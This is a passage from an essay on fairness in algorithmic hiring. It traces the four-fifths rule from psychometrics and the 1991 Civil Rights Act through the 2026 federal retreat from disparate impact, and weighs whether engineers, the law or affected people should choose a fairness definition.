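A gap of that size does not decide a lawsuit. The applicant has to show that a particular practice causes the disparate impact. The employer can then defend the practice by showing that it is job related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by identifying an equally effective alternative that has a smaller disparate impact and that the employer refuses to adopt. Under the Guidelines, the usual defence was a validation study, which checks whether people who do well on a test also do well in the job.

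The agencies also allowed for chance. If an employer hires five of ten applicants from one group and three of ten from another, the ratio is 0.6. One more hire from the second group would raise it to 0.8, so the agencies might ignore the gap. With thousands of applicants, they might act even on a ratio above 0.8.

Computer scientists adopted the ratio but left out most of the legal test around it. Feldman, Friedler and colleagues used the 80% rule to define disparate impact in *Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact* (2015). AI Fairness 360, a toolkit that IBM released in 2018, has a "disparate impact" metric that divides one group's selection rate by another's. Aequitas, an auditing toolkit from the University of Chicago, uses 80% as its default threshold. In *The Four-Fifths Rule Is Not Disparate Impact* (2022), Watkins, McKenna and Chen object that this approach treats a rule of thumb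 as a legal doctrine. The software has no step for an employer to justify a gap, and engineers apply it to decisions that the Guidelines never covered, such as loans.

The ratio can also miss large differences in rejection rates. An employer who accepts 99% of one group and 90% of another gets a ratio of 0.91 and passes, although the second group is rejected ten times as often.

In the hiring example, the single cutoff selects 50% of group A and 20% of group B, which gives a ratio of 0.4. The table compares this cutoff with three other ways to fill the 700 jobs. One of them moves just enough jobs to group B to raise the ratio to 0.8.

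| Rule | Hired (A, B) | Ratio of selection rates | Good hires | Same cutoff for both groups? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single cutoff | 500, 200 | 0.40 (fails) | 560 | Yes |
| Just enough to pass | about 389, 311 | 0.80 (passes) | about 493 | No |
| Equal opportunity | about 365, 335 | 0.92 (passes) | about 479 | No |
| Demographic parity | 350, 350 | 1.00 (passes) | 470 | No |

The compromise halfway between the single cutoff and equal opportunity, which might have appealed to a divided public, fails the four-fifths rule with a ratio of 0.62. A perfect predictor would also fail, because its selection rates of 50% and 32% give a ratio of 0.64. Failing the rule therefore doesn't prove that a test is bad. The law dealt with this by letting employers justify the gap, but an engineer who looks only at the ratio can't tell a perfect test from a careless one.

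All three rules that pass use a different cutoff for each group. If the groups differ by race or sex, the employer avoids a claim of disparate impact but invites one of disparate treatment, because it is treating people differently based on a protected attribute. American politicians have already fought once over separate cutoffs, for pencil-and-paper tests.

### The earlier dispute over test scores

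Psychometricians, who design and study psychological tests, began to propose definitions of a fair test soon after the Civil Rights Act. Ben Hutchinson and Margaret Mitchell recount this history in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (2019), and many of the definitions resemble those now used in machine learning. In the 1960s, Anne Cleary defined a test as biased if its scores consistently overpredicted or underpredicted one group's performance. Her definition was a forerunner of calibration. In 1973, Nancy Cole proposed what is now called equal opportunity, more than forty years before Hardt and colleagues did so for machine learning.

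Robert Thorndike proposed instead in 1971 that each group should receive places in proportion to the number of its members who would succeed. With base rates of 50% and 32%, the employer would give about 427 of the 700 jobs to group A and 273 to group B. Capable applicants would still have unequal chances, 68% in group A and 55% in group B, and group B's selection rate would be 64% of group A's.

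Richard Darlington pointed out in the same year that such definitions conflict. He suggested that whoever runs the selection should decide how much performance they would give up to select more members of a group, and put that number openly into the formula. The weight that Rambachan and colleagues' social planner gives to a disadvantaged group serves much the same purpose.

In 1976, John Hunter and Frank Schmidt tied the definitions to ethical positions. An unqualified individualist wants to select the people with the best predicted performance and will use any information that improves the prediction, including race. A qualified individualist has the same aim but refuses to use race, even when it would improve the prediction. A supporter of quotas wants each group to receive a preset share of the places. Hunter and Schmidt linked Cleary's definition to individualism and Thorndike's to quotas.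 They concluded that nobody could define the fair use of a test through statistics alone, without examining what causes the differences between groups.

Research on the definitions faded soon afterwards without producing agreement, but the government still had to decide how to score its tests. The US Employment Service, which refers job seekers to employers, used an aptitude test on which black and Hispanic applicants had lower average scores. From 1981 it encouraged local offices to report each person's score as a percentile within one of three groups: black, Hispanic and everyone else. An employer who took the top 35% on this scale would select 35% of each group, as demographic parity requires in the hiring example.

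Opponents called the practice race-norming. The Justice Department objected to it in 1986, and the Labor Department asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the test. The academy's panel backed score adjustments in 1989, for a reason closer to Cole's than to a belief in quotas. The test predicted performance imperfectly, so it screened out many applicants who would have done well, and it screened out a larger share of such applicants among minorities. Adjusting the scores would give equally good workers a more equal chance of a referral.

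The hiring example shows how this reasoning could support within-group scoring, since switching from equal opportunity to demographic parity moves only about 15 jobs. The less a score indicates who is capable, the more similar the two rules become. A panel concerned about capable applicants and an activist who wanted proportional representation could therefore support nearly the same policy.

In the Civil Rights Act of 1991, Congress banned adjusting the scores of employment-related tests, or using different cutoffs for them, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The act also wrote disparate impact into Title VII and made it easier to prove than it had been under a 1989 Supreme Court ruling. President George H. W. Bush had vetoed an earlier version of the bill in 1990, saying it would lead to quotas. The final act passed the Senate by 93 votes to 5.

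Each side got something from this settlement. An employer had to justify a test that excluded one group more than another, but could not adjust the scores to fix it. The employer could instead validate the test, replace it or recruit more widely. If a model's score counts as an employment-related test, the 1991 act also rules out three of the four rows in the table above, whatever one thinks of disparate impact.

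### The federal government changes sides

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, "Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy" (*DOJ Opinion on EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines*, a 2026 briefing by the law firm Clark Hill). The order was meant to remove disparate-impact liability from federal policy as far as possible, on the ground that such liability all but forces employers to consider race. According to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026), the order led the Justice Department and the EEOC to stop using disparate-impact theory in enforcement.

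An executive order cannot repeal a statute. In February 2026 the EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, asked the Justice Department whether Title VII's disparate-impact provisions were constitutional as the commission interpreted them. The department's Office of Legal Counsel advises the president and federal agencies on the law. Its reply, *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), dated 9 June, concluded that the Guidelines were unconstitutional.

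The Office of Legal Counsel starts from the view that the Constitution and Title VII guarantee equal treatment, not equal results. It argues that almost every job requirement affects some group more than others, so an employer who fears a lawsuit has to watch the racial results of its decisions and then change them. Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano*. New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done better than others. The Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that the city had violated Title VII because it lacked strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate-impact case. The office concludes that the threat of liability can cause racial discrimination even where no liability exists.

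The office then argued that because the Constitution bars the government from discriminating by race, the government also may not pressure private employers to do so. *Ricci* left open whether Title VII's disparate-impact provisions are compatible with that principle. The office proposed keeping disparate impact only as a way to detect hidden intentional discrimination. It modeled this proposal on *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 ruling in which the Supreme Court narrowed a similar test under the Voting Rights Act.

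Three limits would apply under this narrower test:

- A practice counts as a business necessity if it is a rational way to serve a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests, background checks, SAT scores and high-school graduation requirements are presumptively job related.
- The applicant must prove that the specific practice caused the gap, and that outside factors or other practices did not.
- The applicant must identify an alternative that has a smaller impact and serves the employer's purpose equally well, taking cost into account.

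The office also attacked the burden of validation. Depending on the type of study, the Guidelines listed 19, 25 or 34 "essential" items of documentation, including means, standard deviations and statistical adjustments. The lawyers thought this far exceeded what Title VII requires and encouraged employers to avoid validation by balancing their results instead.

This argument correctly describes the pressure on the employer in the hiring example, who can reach a ratio of 0.8 by moving 111 jobs. But the 1991 act already forbids doing this by adjusting scores or cutoffs. An employer who obeys both halves of the act has to show that the test works or find a better one. The office's case therefore depends on showing that employers respond to the first half by breaking the second. *Ricci* doesn't show how often this happens, because it concerns only one city's decision.

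The narrower test is also hard to reconcile with *Griggs*. The office presumes that aptitude tests and high-school requirements are job-related, but the Court ruled against Duke Power for using both. The office replies that Duke Power probably did mean to discriminate, because it had rigidly segregated its jobs and introduced a new test on the day Title VII took effect. That would justify the outcome, but the Court instead reasoned that good intentions do not rescue a test that creates needless barriers. In 1991, Congress stated that it meant to restore the business necessity standard from *Griggs* and later cases, as it stood before the Court weakened it in 1989.

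### What the commission did next

The opinion guides federal agencies and does not bind courts. DirectEmployers (2026), an association of employers, told its members that the law had not "changed overnight". But the agencies moved quickly, and on 29 June the EEOC withdrew its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action. Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026) warned that employers who had relied on those guidelines in good faith could no longer use them as a defence.

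The federal personnel office, OPM, removed the Uniform Guidelines from its own hiring regulations, citing the June opinion. The change took effect on 31 July, but federal agencies must still use job-related selection procedures (NT Lakis, *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*). In October, the EEOC voted to withdraw 2012 guidance on screening applicants with criminal records (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*).

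On 8 December 2026, the EEOC approved a final rule to rescind the Uniform Guidelines, according to *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026) from SHRM, the professional body for human resources staff. TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* reports that the vote was 2–1, and that it covered the four-fifths rule but left disparate-impact liability under Title VII in place. An applicant can still sue, and a court can still consider whether a gap in selection rates is large enough to matter, but the commission no longer offers 80% as the threshold.

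On the same day, the commission ended a 1966 requirement that employers with at least 100 workers, and federal contractors with at least 50, report the race and sex of their workers each year. In WGAU's *US civil rights agency drops 60-year-old requirement* (2026), Lucas argues that the reports encouraged people to assume that any disparity resulted from discrimination, and gave companies a reason to "manage those numbers" through illegal quotas. Lucas told NPR in *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026) that some companies had offered hiring managers money for meeting diversity targets.

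Kalpana Kotagal, the only Democrat on the commission, voted against. Kotagal argued that without the reports, the EEOC would find it harder to tell whether one worker's complaint was part of a pattern. In April, according to WGAU, the commission settled a case against a waste company accused of rejecting qualified women as drivers. The reports had shown one woman among roughly 50 employees over four years.

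Both kinds of misuse can happen, and a reported disparity does not show which one occurred. A low number of women may result from discrimination or from who applied, and a sudden rise may result from fairer hiring or from a quota. NPR notes that the data rarely proved discrimination, though investigators often looked at it first. Lucas says the commission can still demand the data for particular investigations, but someone must first have a reason to open one.

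Lucas's view of who should see such data may be more worrying for engineers. Lucas told NPR that only a company's lawyers and human resources staff should know the race and sex of its employees. Without that information, engineers cannot check a model's error rates for each group, or even calculate the ratio of 0.4. The company could have its lawyers run the audit, but then the engineers would depend on the lawyers to learn that the model had a problem.

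### States, courts and Europe

In September 2026 the attorneys general of Massachusetts and 13 other states, all Democrats, published *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*. They maintain that disparate-impact liability is constitutional and say they will keep enforcing it. They argue that it removes needless barriers and exposes disguised intentional discrimination. They also argue that neither the president nor a federal agency can rewrite a law that Congress passed. An employer may still justify a gap by the specific needs of the business.

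The statement about who can rewrite statutes is correct, but it does not address the constitutional argument. If a court ruled that disparate-impact liability violates equal protection, Congress's approval would not make it constitutional. State laws that impose the same liability would then be open to the same objection, because the Constitution also requires states to treat people equally.

Colorado went further than existing civil rights law. In 2024 it passed an act requiring companies to take reasonable care against "algorithmic discrimination" by AI systems used for important decisions such as hiring, and it defined the term to include unlawful differences in impact. The legislature later postponed the act from February to June 2026. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order against state AI laws that singled out Colorado's and suggested it could force models to produce false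 results. Whether it would do so depends on the employer's records. If managers underrate group B, correcting the scores makes them more accurate, but if the appraisals are right, raising group B's scores to close the gap would make them less accurate.

Private lawsuits do not depend on what the EEOC chooses to enforce. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant claims that a software company's screening tools rejected people because of race, age and disability. In May 2025, a federal judge in California allowed the age claim to go forward on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. A separate statute covers age discrimination, which the Office of Legal Counsel expressly left out of its opinion. An employer that stopped checking its model altogether would therefore still face legal risk, even if every court adopted the office's view of Title VII.

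European Union law has a similar pair of concepts, direct and indirect discrimination, but no four-fifths rule. Indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral rule puts one group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Courts judge the size of the disadvantage case by case. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell argue in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021) that engineers cannot turn such contextual judgements into a single threshold. The EU's AI Act classes hiring systems as high-risk and requires their providers to examine training data for bias. It also permits providers, under strict conditions, to process sensitive data such as ethnicity to find and correct bias, but it does not name a fairness definition that the system must meet. European engineers thus have less to copy from the law, and a change of government is less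 likely to remove what they do copy, but they also get less help deciding when a gap is too large.

### The same employer under rival readings

Suppose groups A and B differ in race and the employer wants to keep the single cutoff. Under the 1978 Guidelines, the employer would have to show that the score is valid because the ratio is 0.4. The employer has a good case, since 80% of High scorers do the job well and only 20% of Low scorers do. But the Guidelines also told employers to check performance ratings for bias, so a study based on the managers' appraisals might not be enough. An applicant who proposed the equal opportunity rule as an alternative would have trouble, because that rule loses about 81 good hires and uses race to set the cutoffs.

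Under the Office of Legal Counsel's reading, the employer would win much sooner. The score is a rational way to choose staff, and the employer could argue that the gap comes from differences in schooling that it did not create. It would probably win even with a far worse model. If 52% of High scorers and 48% of Low scorers did the job well, the score would still have some connection to the job, and an applicant would have to find a better test to challenge it.

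The two readings therefore agree more about the accurate model in the example than about a poor one. They may differ most over the routine engineering practice of training several models and comparing them. Suppose two models each produce 560 good hires and apply the same cutoff to everyone, but one has a ratio of 0.4 and the other 0.6. On the traditional reading, an employer who knows about the second model and refuses it risks losing at the last step.

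The office also treats refusing an alternative with no drawbacks as evidence of bad intent. Yet it holds that even a neutral action is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance. An employer who picks the second model because of its ratio might seem to be doing this. The office could answer that removing an arbitrary barrier is different from balancing the numbers. But a court could not infer the team's motive from the mathematics, and an engineer's notes on why the team preferred one model might support either account.

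### What a borrowed definition inherits

The number 0.8 in a fairness toolkit began as a compromise on a Californian panel, gained authority from four federal agencies and lost much of it in a 2–1 vote. The code did not change. A company whose policy reads only "ratio of at least 0.8, as the EEOC requires" now has no reason for its threshold. A company that had recorded why a large gap in selection rates mattered, for example because its managers might underrate some applicants, could keep the check whatever happened to the number.

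Engineers who borrow a legal definition can also adopt one part of a political compromise and ignore the rest. In 1991, Congress gave supporters of disparate impact their test and gave opponents of quotas a ban on adjusting scores by group. AI Fairness 360 offers the disparate impact ratio together with methods that improve it by using different decision rules for different groups. Hardt and colleagues' proof explains why the two belong together mathematically. But in American hiring, these methods make the kind of adjustment that Congress outlawed in the same compromise.

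When engineers take a fairness definition from a law, people who oppose the law may oppose the definition too. When both parties accepted the 1991 act, an engineer could present the four-fifths rule as ordinary compliance. After the votes of 2026, keeping the rule can look like resistance to the administration, and deleting it can look like support. Switching to equal opportunity would not avoid the dispute, because that definition needs group-specific cutoffs, which are at the centre of the dispute. A single cutoff needs no adjustment and is favoured under the Justice Department's reading, but an employer in California or Massachusetts who uses one still has to justify the gap between groups.

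## Should engineers act on their own judgement or follow the law?

Suppose an employer asks its engineers to make its hiring system fair and says nothing more. American law rules out some designs but leaves many open, and officials disagree about how to read it. The engineers could treat fairness as somebody else's job, use their own judgement, or do only what the law requires.

### Leaving social questions to others

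Bian and You have come across the first view in conversations with other computer scientists and in peer reviews. It holds that computer scientists don't know enough social science to say which groups are privileged or disadvantaged. It also holds that they should only define fairness mathematically, and that a correct definition should apply in every context.

*Fairness Across Fields* (Valença and de Souza Santos, 2026) compared 45 reviews of fairness research in software engineering with 25 studies from human sciences such as law and sociology. All 45 engineering reviews defined fairness by how a system distributes its results, and 19 treated it as a formal property that engineers can specify and verify. 23 of the 25 human sciences studies treated fairness as a product of history, power and inequality.

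The contrast comes partly from how they chose studies. They accepted only human-science studies that explored the social effects of algorithms or criticised engineers' approaches, so a philosopher's defence of a statistical definition might not have qualified. The comparison also covers only what researchers write, not what engineers do at work.

Engineers can easily misjudge why two groups differ, as the first view holds, but no single mathematical definition of fairness suits every context, because the main definitions conflict when base rates differ. Applying one everywhere would produce strange results. Demographic parity in breast cancer treatment would mean treating men and women at the same rate, although the disease is about a hundred times more common in women. The employer's single cutoff would satisfy predictive parity even if biased appraisals hid how many capable applicants from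 group B it rejected.

A system can also meet a definition of fairness and still treat people badly. Green and Hu (2018), in *The Myth in the Methodology*, point out that COMPAS was often wrong about both black and white defendants. A defendant can object to those errors without comparing the two groups' error rates.

Bian and You reply to their colleagues that researchers who lack knowledge of society should acquire it. If a paper had no experiments because its authors did not know how to run them, reviewers would not accept that excuse, so they should not accept ignorance of society as an excuse in fairness research. Some colleagues had argued that fairness should cover every attribute, including eye colour and eating habits. Bian and You answer that a company does not discriminate against vegetarians by serving them different food, whereas eye colour can matter because it often indicates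 ethnicity. Distinguishing these cases requires knowledge of society because no formula separates them.

This answers the excuse of ignorance well, but it does not show that engineers have the right to decide. An engineer who had read everything about group B's schools would understand the 32% base rate better, but would still have to choose between equal opportunity and the single cutoff. Knowing more would not give the engineer the authority to make that choice for 2,000 applicants.

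Bian and You also write that "technology itself is neutral" and that its effects depend on how people use it. This is hard to reconcile with their warning that an unsuitable fairness measure can do harm when it guides a model's training, since that harm is in the model before anyone uses it. They may mean only that a formula is neutral until someone applies it, but that would not cover a trained hiring model, because someone has already chosen its target variable and data. Their opponents could also use the claim to argue that engineers can leave ethics to users.

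### Taking a stand

Green (2018), in *Data Science as Political Action*, rejects that defence. Green gives the example of American cities in the 1920s, where the arrival of cars had caused chaos. Officials asked traffic engineers for a neutral, scientific solution. The engineers aimed for efficiency and retimed the signals so that cars could flow freely. According to the historian Peter Norton, whom Green cites, pursuing this seemingly neutral goal helped turn streets into places for motorists where pedestrians did not belong.

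Green concludes that data scientists are political actors, in the broad sense that they help determine who gets what. Green argues that they should be open about their commitments and judge their work by its effects on people's lives, but does not expect them to share one political outlook or have a precise answer to every political question.

Skirpan and Gorelick (2017), in *The Authority of "Fair" in Machine Learning*, turn this into a test for each system. A system can be fair only if the team justifies its definition of fairness for that context and gives the people affected a way to accept or dispute it. The team should also ask whether it is fair to build the system at all. People judged two uses of similar predictions differently. Researchers had published models that predicted mental health from social media posts, apparently without much objection, but many users were angry when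 news emerged that Facebook was classifying teenagers as feeling "insecure" or "worthless".

Skirpan and Gorelick separate goals that almost everyone shares, such as spotting tumours on scans, from disputed ones, such as predicting who will reoffend. Hiring is closer to the disputed kind, because people disagree about what makes a good employee. In the hiring example, the engineers would have to explain why their rule suits this job and let rejected applicants challenge it. The chance to challenge the rule could matter a great deal, because the single cutoff rejects all 260 capable applicants with Low scores.

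Professional codes also assign responsibility to engineers. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest society of computing professionals, revised its code of ethics in 2018 for the first time since 1992. Under the revised code, members should "be fair and take action not to discriminate". The code does not specify which definition of fairness to use, so one engineer could cite it to support equal opportunity and another to support the single cutoff. Green adds that such codes rarely come with a way to hold violators accountable, and cites a small experiment in which showing software engineers the ACM code did not change their behaviour.

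The obvious objection to engineers acting on their own judgement is that nobody authorised them to do so. If the employer asks them to choose a rule and then approves it, the choice at least has the employer's authority. An engineer who quietly builds in equal opportunity out of personal conviction has authority from no one, yet that choice lowers a capable group A member's chance of a job from 80% under the single cutoff to 58%.

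Green warns against letting unelected experts make core decisions out of public view, and Skirpan and Gorelick warn against a small elite deciding what is fair. All three want engineers to argue openly and to involve the people affected. Openness helps because others can object before the system goes live, but an applicant who reads a well-argued justification may still have had no say in the decision.

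Engineers are also unrepresentative. Selling and Strimling (2026), in *Shaping AI from within*, find that the values and political leanings of AI developers differ significantly from those of the public, though they describe the research as limited and often contradictory. Green considers the profession's lack of diversity a form of democratic exclusion, because people who have no part in building these systems lose political influence. Brian Brackeen, a founder of a facial recognition company, refused to sell to the police, citing his personal connection to the technology as a black executive. A more diverse profession would probably notice more problems, but it would still be unelected, and its members could not claim to speak for everyone of their race or sex.

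Engineers also disagree with each other. Green notes that the "data for good" movement includes projects to hold police accountable and projects to help police classify gang crimes. If every engineer followed their own judgement, a capable applicant from group B might have a 50% chance at one firm and a 58% chance at another, and either firm's rule might change when its lead engineer left. For private firms, this variation can reasonably be defended on the grounds that employers already differ in whom they want and that several rules are less dangerous than a single bad one. That defence doesn't work for courts or welfare offices, because people usually can't take their case elsewhere.

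Engineers need less of a mandate to refuse to build a system, because refusing does not impose a fairness definition on anyone. Valença and de Souza Santos found that 7 of the 25 human-science studies supported refusal, on the grounds that some technologies, such as surveillance systems, cannot be made fair. Refusal was not among the twelve approaches they listed from the engineering reviews.

Engineers have the strongest case for refusing when they object to the system's purpose. The Pretrial Justice Institute, an American reform group, had long promoted risk scores for defendants awaiting trial. Green recounts that in 2020 it declared that the scores could no longer be part of the solution. A better fairness definition would not resolve the objection of an engineer who agreed. But an engineer who objects only to the single cutoff has less reason to refuse, since the employer could change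 the cutoff and keep the model.

### Deferring to the law

The American civil engineer Samuel Florman argued in the 1970s that engineers should leave decisions about contested social values to the law and public institutions. Critics at the time wanted engineers to protect the public by following their consciences. Florman replied that engineers disagree about the public good as much as anyone else and have no right to set society's goals. He thought legislators, regulators and courts should decide, for example, how much safety is worth paying for, while engineers should advise them and then work competently within the rules. He accepted that an engineer could refuse work on grounds of conscience.

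In a democracy, following the law gives citizens a more equal say. The engineer gets one vote like everyone else, instead of personally controlling how 2,000 applicants are treated. It also makes decisions easier to challenge. Voters can remove a legislator and applicants can sue an employer, but most applicants will never learn which engineer set the cutoff. A public rule also lets employers and applicants know in advance what to expect.

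Green would answer that existing institutions aren't neutral either. American police do much less about wage theft, in which employers withhold pay they owe, than about other theft, although Green cites research that wage theft takes more money than all other kinds of theft combined. Engineers who train a model on police records to predict crime will reproduce this pattern. But wage theft is already illegal, so the example shows a problem with deferring to what officials do, which can differ from what the law requires.

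Engineers who want to follow the law may also find that it gives them little guidance. Anti-discrimination laws rarely specify a definition of fairness, let alone a metric. Wong points out that when researchers base a definition on the law, they still choose which legal idea to use, and the public rarely has any influence on that choice. An engineer who says "the law requires this" may therefore be giving a personal interpretation of the law.

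Wong also argues that existing law can miss new kinds of discrimination. A model might give low scores to people who apply late at night from old phones. These applicants may have nothing else in common, and no law protects them as a group. A court might intervene if most of them belonged to one race, but otherwise only the engineers might know that the group existed. The engineers would then have to judge whether the pattern was unfair or just a useful predictor.

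Wong adds that legislation changes slowly, so definitions based on it tend to be conservative. Slow change also makes the law predictable, since employers and applicants could plan little around a law that changed as fast as the technology. However, enforcement can change much faster than legislation, as American employers found in 2026.

The law can also be unjust. In the 1930s, the US Federal Housing Administration told its valuers to mark down racially mixed neighbourhoods when deciding which mortgages to insure. A computer model that followed this policy would have automated segregation. The usual reasons for deferring to the law were weak here, because many black Americans in the South could not vote and had little chance of overturning the policy in court. Engineers have more reason to defer to a rule when the people it burdens had a say in making it and can challenge it. Under the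 ACM code, which takes a similar middle position, members should follow existing rules unless there is a compelling ethical reason not to, challenge unethical rules, and accept responsibility if they break one.

Laws in different places can set different rules for the same system. Northern Ireland requires all but the smallest employers to record whether their workers come from the Protestant or Catholic community, so that they can check for discrimination. France generally forbids employers to collect data on religion. A company with offices in both places can obey both laws, but engineers who defer to the law could then check for a gap between religious groups in Belfast and not in Paris, even if they believe such checks are essential to fairness.

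Even engineers who trust the law completely can't ignore how their system affects it. Green and Hu write that a criminal sentence serves several purposes, including deterring others, rehabilitating the offender, delivering just punishment and preventing further crimes by locking the offender up. Only the risk of further crimes is easy to turn into a score. Judges who see that score may give prevention more weight than the other purposes, which would change sentencing policy without legislative debate. Green and Hu do not measure how often this happens, but anyone who wants elected officials to set sentencing policy has a reason to look for it.

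### Obeying the law and going beyond it

An engineer can obey a law without believing that it determines what is fair. In the hiring example, the engineer might think equal opportunity is the fairest rule but still refuse to use the race-based cutoffs that rule requires, because Congress banned such cutoffs for employment tests in 1991.

An engineer who treats the law as the full answer would stop once the employer's lawyers approved the system. Under the Justice Department's current reading of Title VII, that could mean accepting a score that barely works. An engineer who treats the law as a minimum would also check whether managers underrate group B, and would tell the employer if a second model, using one cutoff for everyone, found as many good hires with a smaller gap between the groups.

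Florman gives better reasons for obeying the law than for treating it as the full answer. A legislature that bans one practice doesn't endorse every other practice, since it may never have considered them or may have left them to employers. An engineer also doesn't need a public mandate to check whether the appraisals are accurate, because checking doesn't impose a contested value on anyone.

Sometimes, though, a legislature has considered a practice and rejected it. An engineer who cannot adjust group B's scores directly might instead search for features whose only purpose is to raise those scores by the same amount. This might comply with the wording of the 1991 act, but it would undo part of Congress's compromise. Someone who defers to the law because citizens should have an equal say has a reason to respect what the law was meant to settle, as well as its wording.

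### If nobody chooses

If the engineers tried to stay neutral by not choosing a fairness definition, the system would probably use the single cutoff by default. A capable applicant from group B who lost out under that cutoff would be no better off than if the engineers had chosen it deliberately.

Green goes further and calls neutrality conservative, meaning that it preserves the status quo. A default always has effects, and they are often conservative, but that depends on what the default replaces. Suppose that before the employer had a model, its managers would have given 600 of the 700 jobs to group A and 100 to group B. The single cutoff would double group B's share. Engineers who declined to choose would then have helped to change the status quo a great deal, in the direction Green would probably prefer.

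It also matters whether anyone with authority has considered the default. If the employer has compared capable applicants' chances in the two groups and decided to keep the single cutoff, engineers who implement it are deferring to the employer. If nobody has made that comparison, engineers have no decision to defer to, so those who want to leave the choice to others have to make sure that someone with authority knows about it.

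### Who decides inside companies

Engineers often cannot act on their own judgement even when they want to. For *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) surveyed 115 people who work with software, mostly experienced programmers, about ethical concerns with systems they had been asked to work on, and interviewed 21 of them. The participants volunteered, so the study can't show how common their experiences are. Their most common concerns were military uses, privacy, advertising and surveillance. Only three mentioned inequality, so the study is better evidence about engineers' power in general than about choices between fairness definitions.

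One case does resemble the hiring example. An engineer had to build a feature that rounded properties' GPS coordinates, which would have wrongly denied some people insurance. The engineer proposed adding a third answer besides yes and no, so that someone could check properties near a boundary. The client said she didn't care. The engineer's manager threatened to fire the engineer, who then quit. The change was technically simple, but the engineer had no authority to make it.

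Engineers had more success when their concern matched the company's interests. One reported an error in safety simulations for construction cranes, and the company, already nervous after several accidents, investigated and found a data entry mistake. Another worried that a facial recognition project could lead to surveillance, and persuaded managers to switch from identifying people to checking whether two pictures showed the same person. The engineer did this partly by arguing that the team was too small for the original plan, but that argument would no longer apply if the managers hired more staff. By contrast, an engineer at a payday lender saw no point in objecting to the business model, because that would have meant asking the founders to close the company.

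Refusal had mixed results. When one engineer refused to release a rushed update to hospital software, managers reconsidered whether they needed it. Another turned down a contract, but the company hired someone else, and the engineer later thought it would have been more ethical to accept the job and do it badly. Some engineers did that, including one who deliberately built a poor tool for getting past spam filters. Secret sabotage would be hard to defend in a hiring system because it would harm applicants, and neither they nor the employer could challenge the engineer's decision if they didn't know about it.

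Engineers' power also depends on how well they could cope with losing their jobs. Widder and colleagues' participants mentioned dependants, medical conditions and debts. One explained that Indian engineers on American H-1B work visas have little time to find a new job before they must leave the country. Another argued that programmers have a special duty to object because they can always find work, and recalled that every developer they knew had kept working through the 2008 financial crisis. That confidence may be out of date. In IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026), the software founder Andrew Duca describes developers' growing fear that they could not replace a lost job.

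IT Brew also reports on a 2024 survey of 421 developers. More than half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company, and 74% said they would build a feature that restricted "certain human freedoms or liberties", such as a security tool for watching citizens. Some of that 74% may think such tools are justified, so the figure does not show that all of them would act against their consciences. *A New Digital Divide?* (2025), by Miklian and Hoelscher, the researchers behind the survey, found that most developers recognised their products' influence on civil liberties and political debate, but that they often faced ethical dilemmas and pressure from their superiors.

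Specialist ethics staff can be vulnerable too. *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (2024) describes how Timnit Gebru lost her job at Google while trying to publish a paper on the environmental costs and biases of large language models. Google said it had accepted her resignation, while Gebru said she was fired. Microsoft later laid off one of its AI ethics teams and said it had moved such work into its product teams.

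Yet engineers make many decisions that managers never see. *Ethics in the Software Development Process* (2020) argues that developers usually have the most influence when they turn a task into working software. In its example, a team has to keep birds off a property, and the manager may not care whether the team uses noise, nets or something that hurts the birds. Similarly, an employer who asks for a fair hiring system may leave the engineers to decide how to handle missing appraisals or which groups to check.

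*The ethical agency of AI developers* (2023), based on interviews with 40 developers, found that the developers had some authority to intervene for ethical reasons but often did not realise how many ethical decisions they made. An engineer who means to defer to the law or an employer may therefore still make value choices without noticing. *Excuses, Excuses* found that developers feel responsible for more than their assigned role but lack a strong professional community that could scrutinise their choices. Without one, an engineer deciding how to treat applicants with missing appraisals may have nobody to ask except the manager who wants the system finished.

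## Should the people affected decide?

The people who choose a fairness definition are rarely the ones affected by it. If the employer keeps the single cutoff, 160 capable applicants from group B get Low scores and miss out on jobs they would have done well. Nobody has asked them about the rule. One alternative is to give people like them a say in the choice, or to let them make it.

### From conflicting definitions to a political choice

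Wong makes this case for fairness definitions in particular. Wong grants that building a fair algorithm would be a technical task if everyone agreed on what fairness meant. But the main definitions conflict, and fairness can conflict with other goods such as public safety, so any choice serves some people's interests better than others'. In the hiring example, the single cutoff suits the employer and group A's High scorers, while demographic parity suits group B's Low scorers.

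Wong then draws on two ideas about what decision-makers owe the people they affect. Moral philosophers have argued that imposing a significant risk on people without their consent is wrong, other things being equal. The single cutoff exposes capable applicants from group B to a 50% risk of wrongful rejection, compared with 20% in group A, so those in group B can reasonably ask what justifies their risk. Political theorists have defended the all-affected principle, that people should have a say, directly or through representatives, in decisions that significantly affect them. Wong concludes that choosing a definition is first of all a political task, which researchers should carry out with the people concerned.

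Wong mentions consent only to illustrate the kind of objection people could raise, so the argument rests mostly on the all-affected principle. That principle needs limits. An employer that moves its office to another city affects who can work there, but few people think every possible applicant should vote on the move. Wong leaves open whose voices should count and which questions should be up for debate.

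### Four conditions for an acceptable decision

Wong borrows a procedure from health care to make the choice. Norman Daniels and James Sabin asked how an insurer or health authority should decide which treatments to fund when no country can afford them all and people disagree about whose claims come first. Their procedure, accountability for reasonableness, sets four conditions under which a patient who loses out has good reason to accept the decision. Wong sees the same problem in algorithmic fairness, where several groups have reasonable claims that are mathematically impossible to satisfy together.

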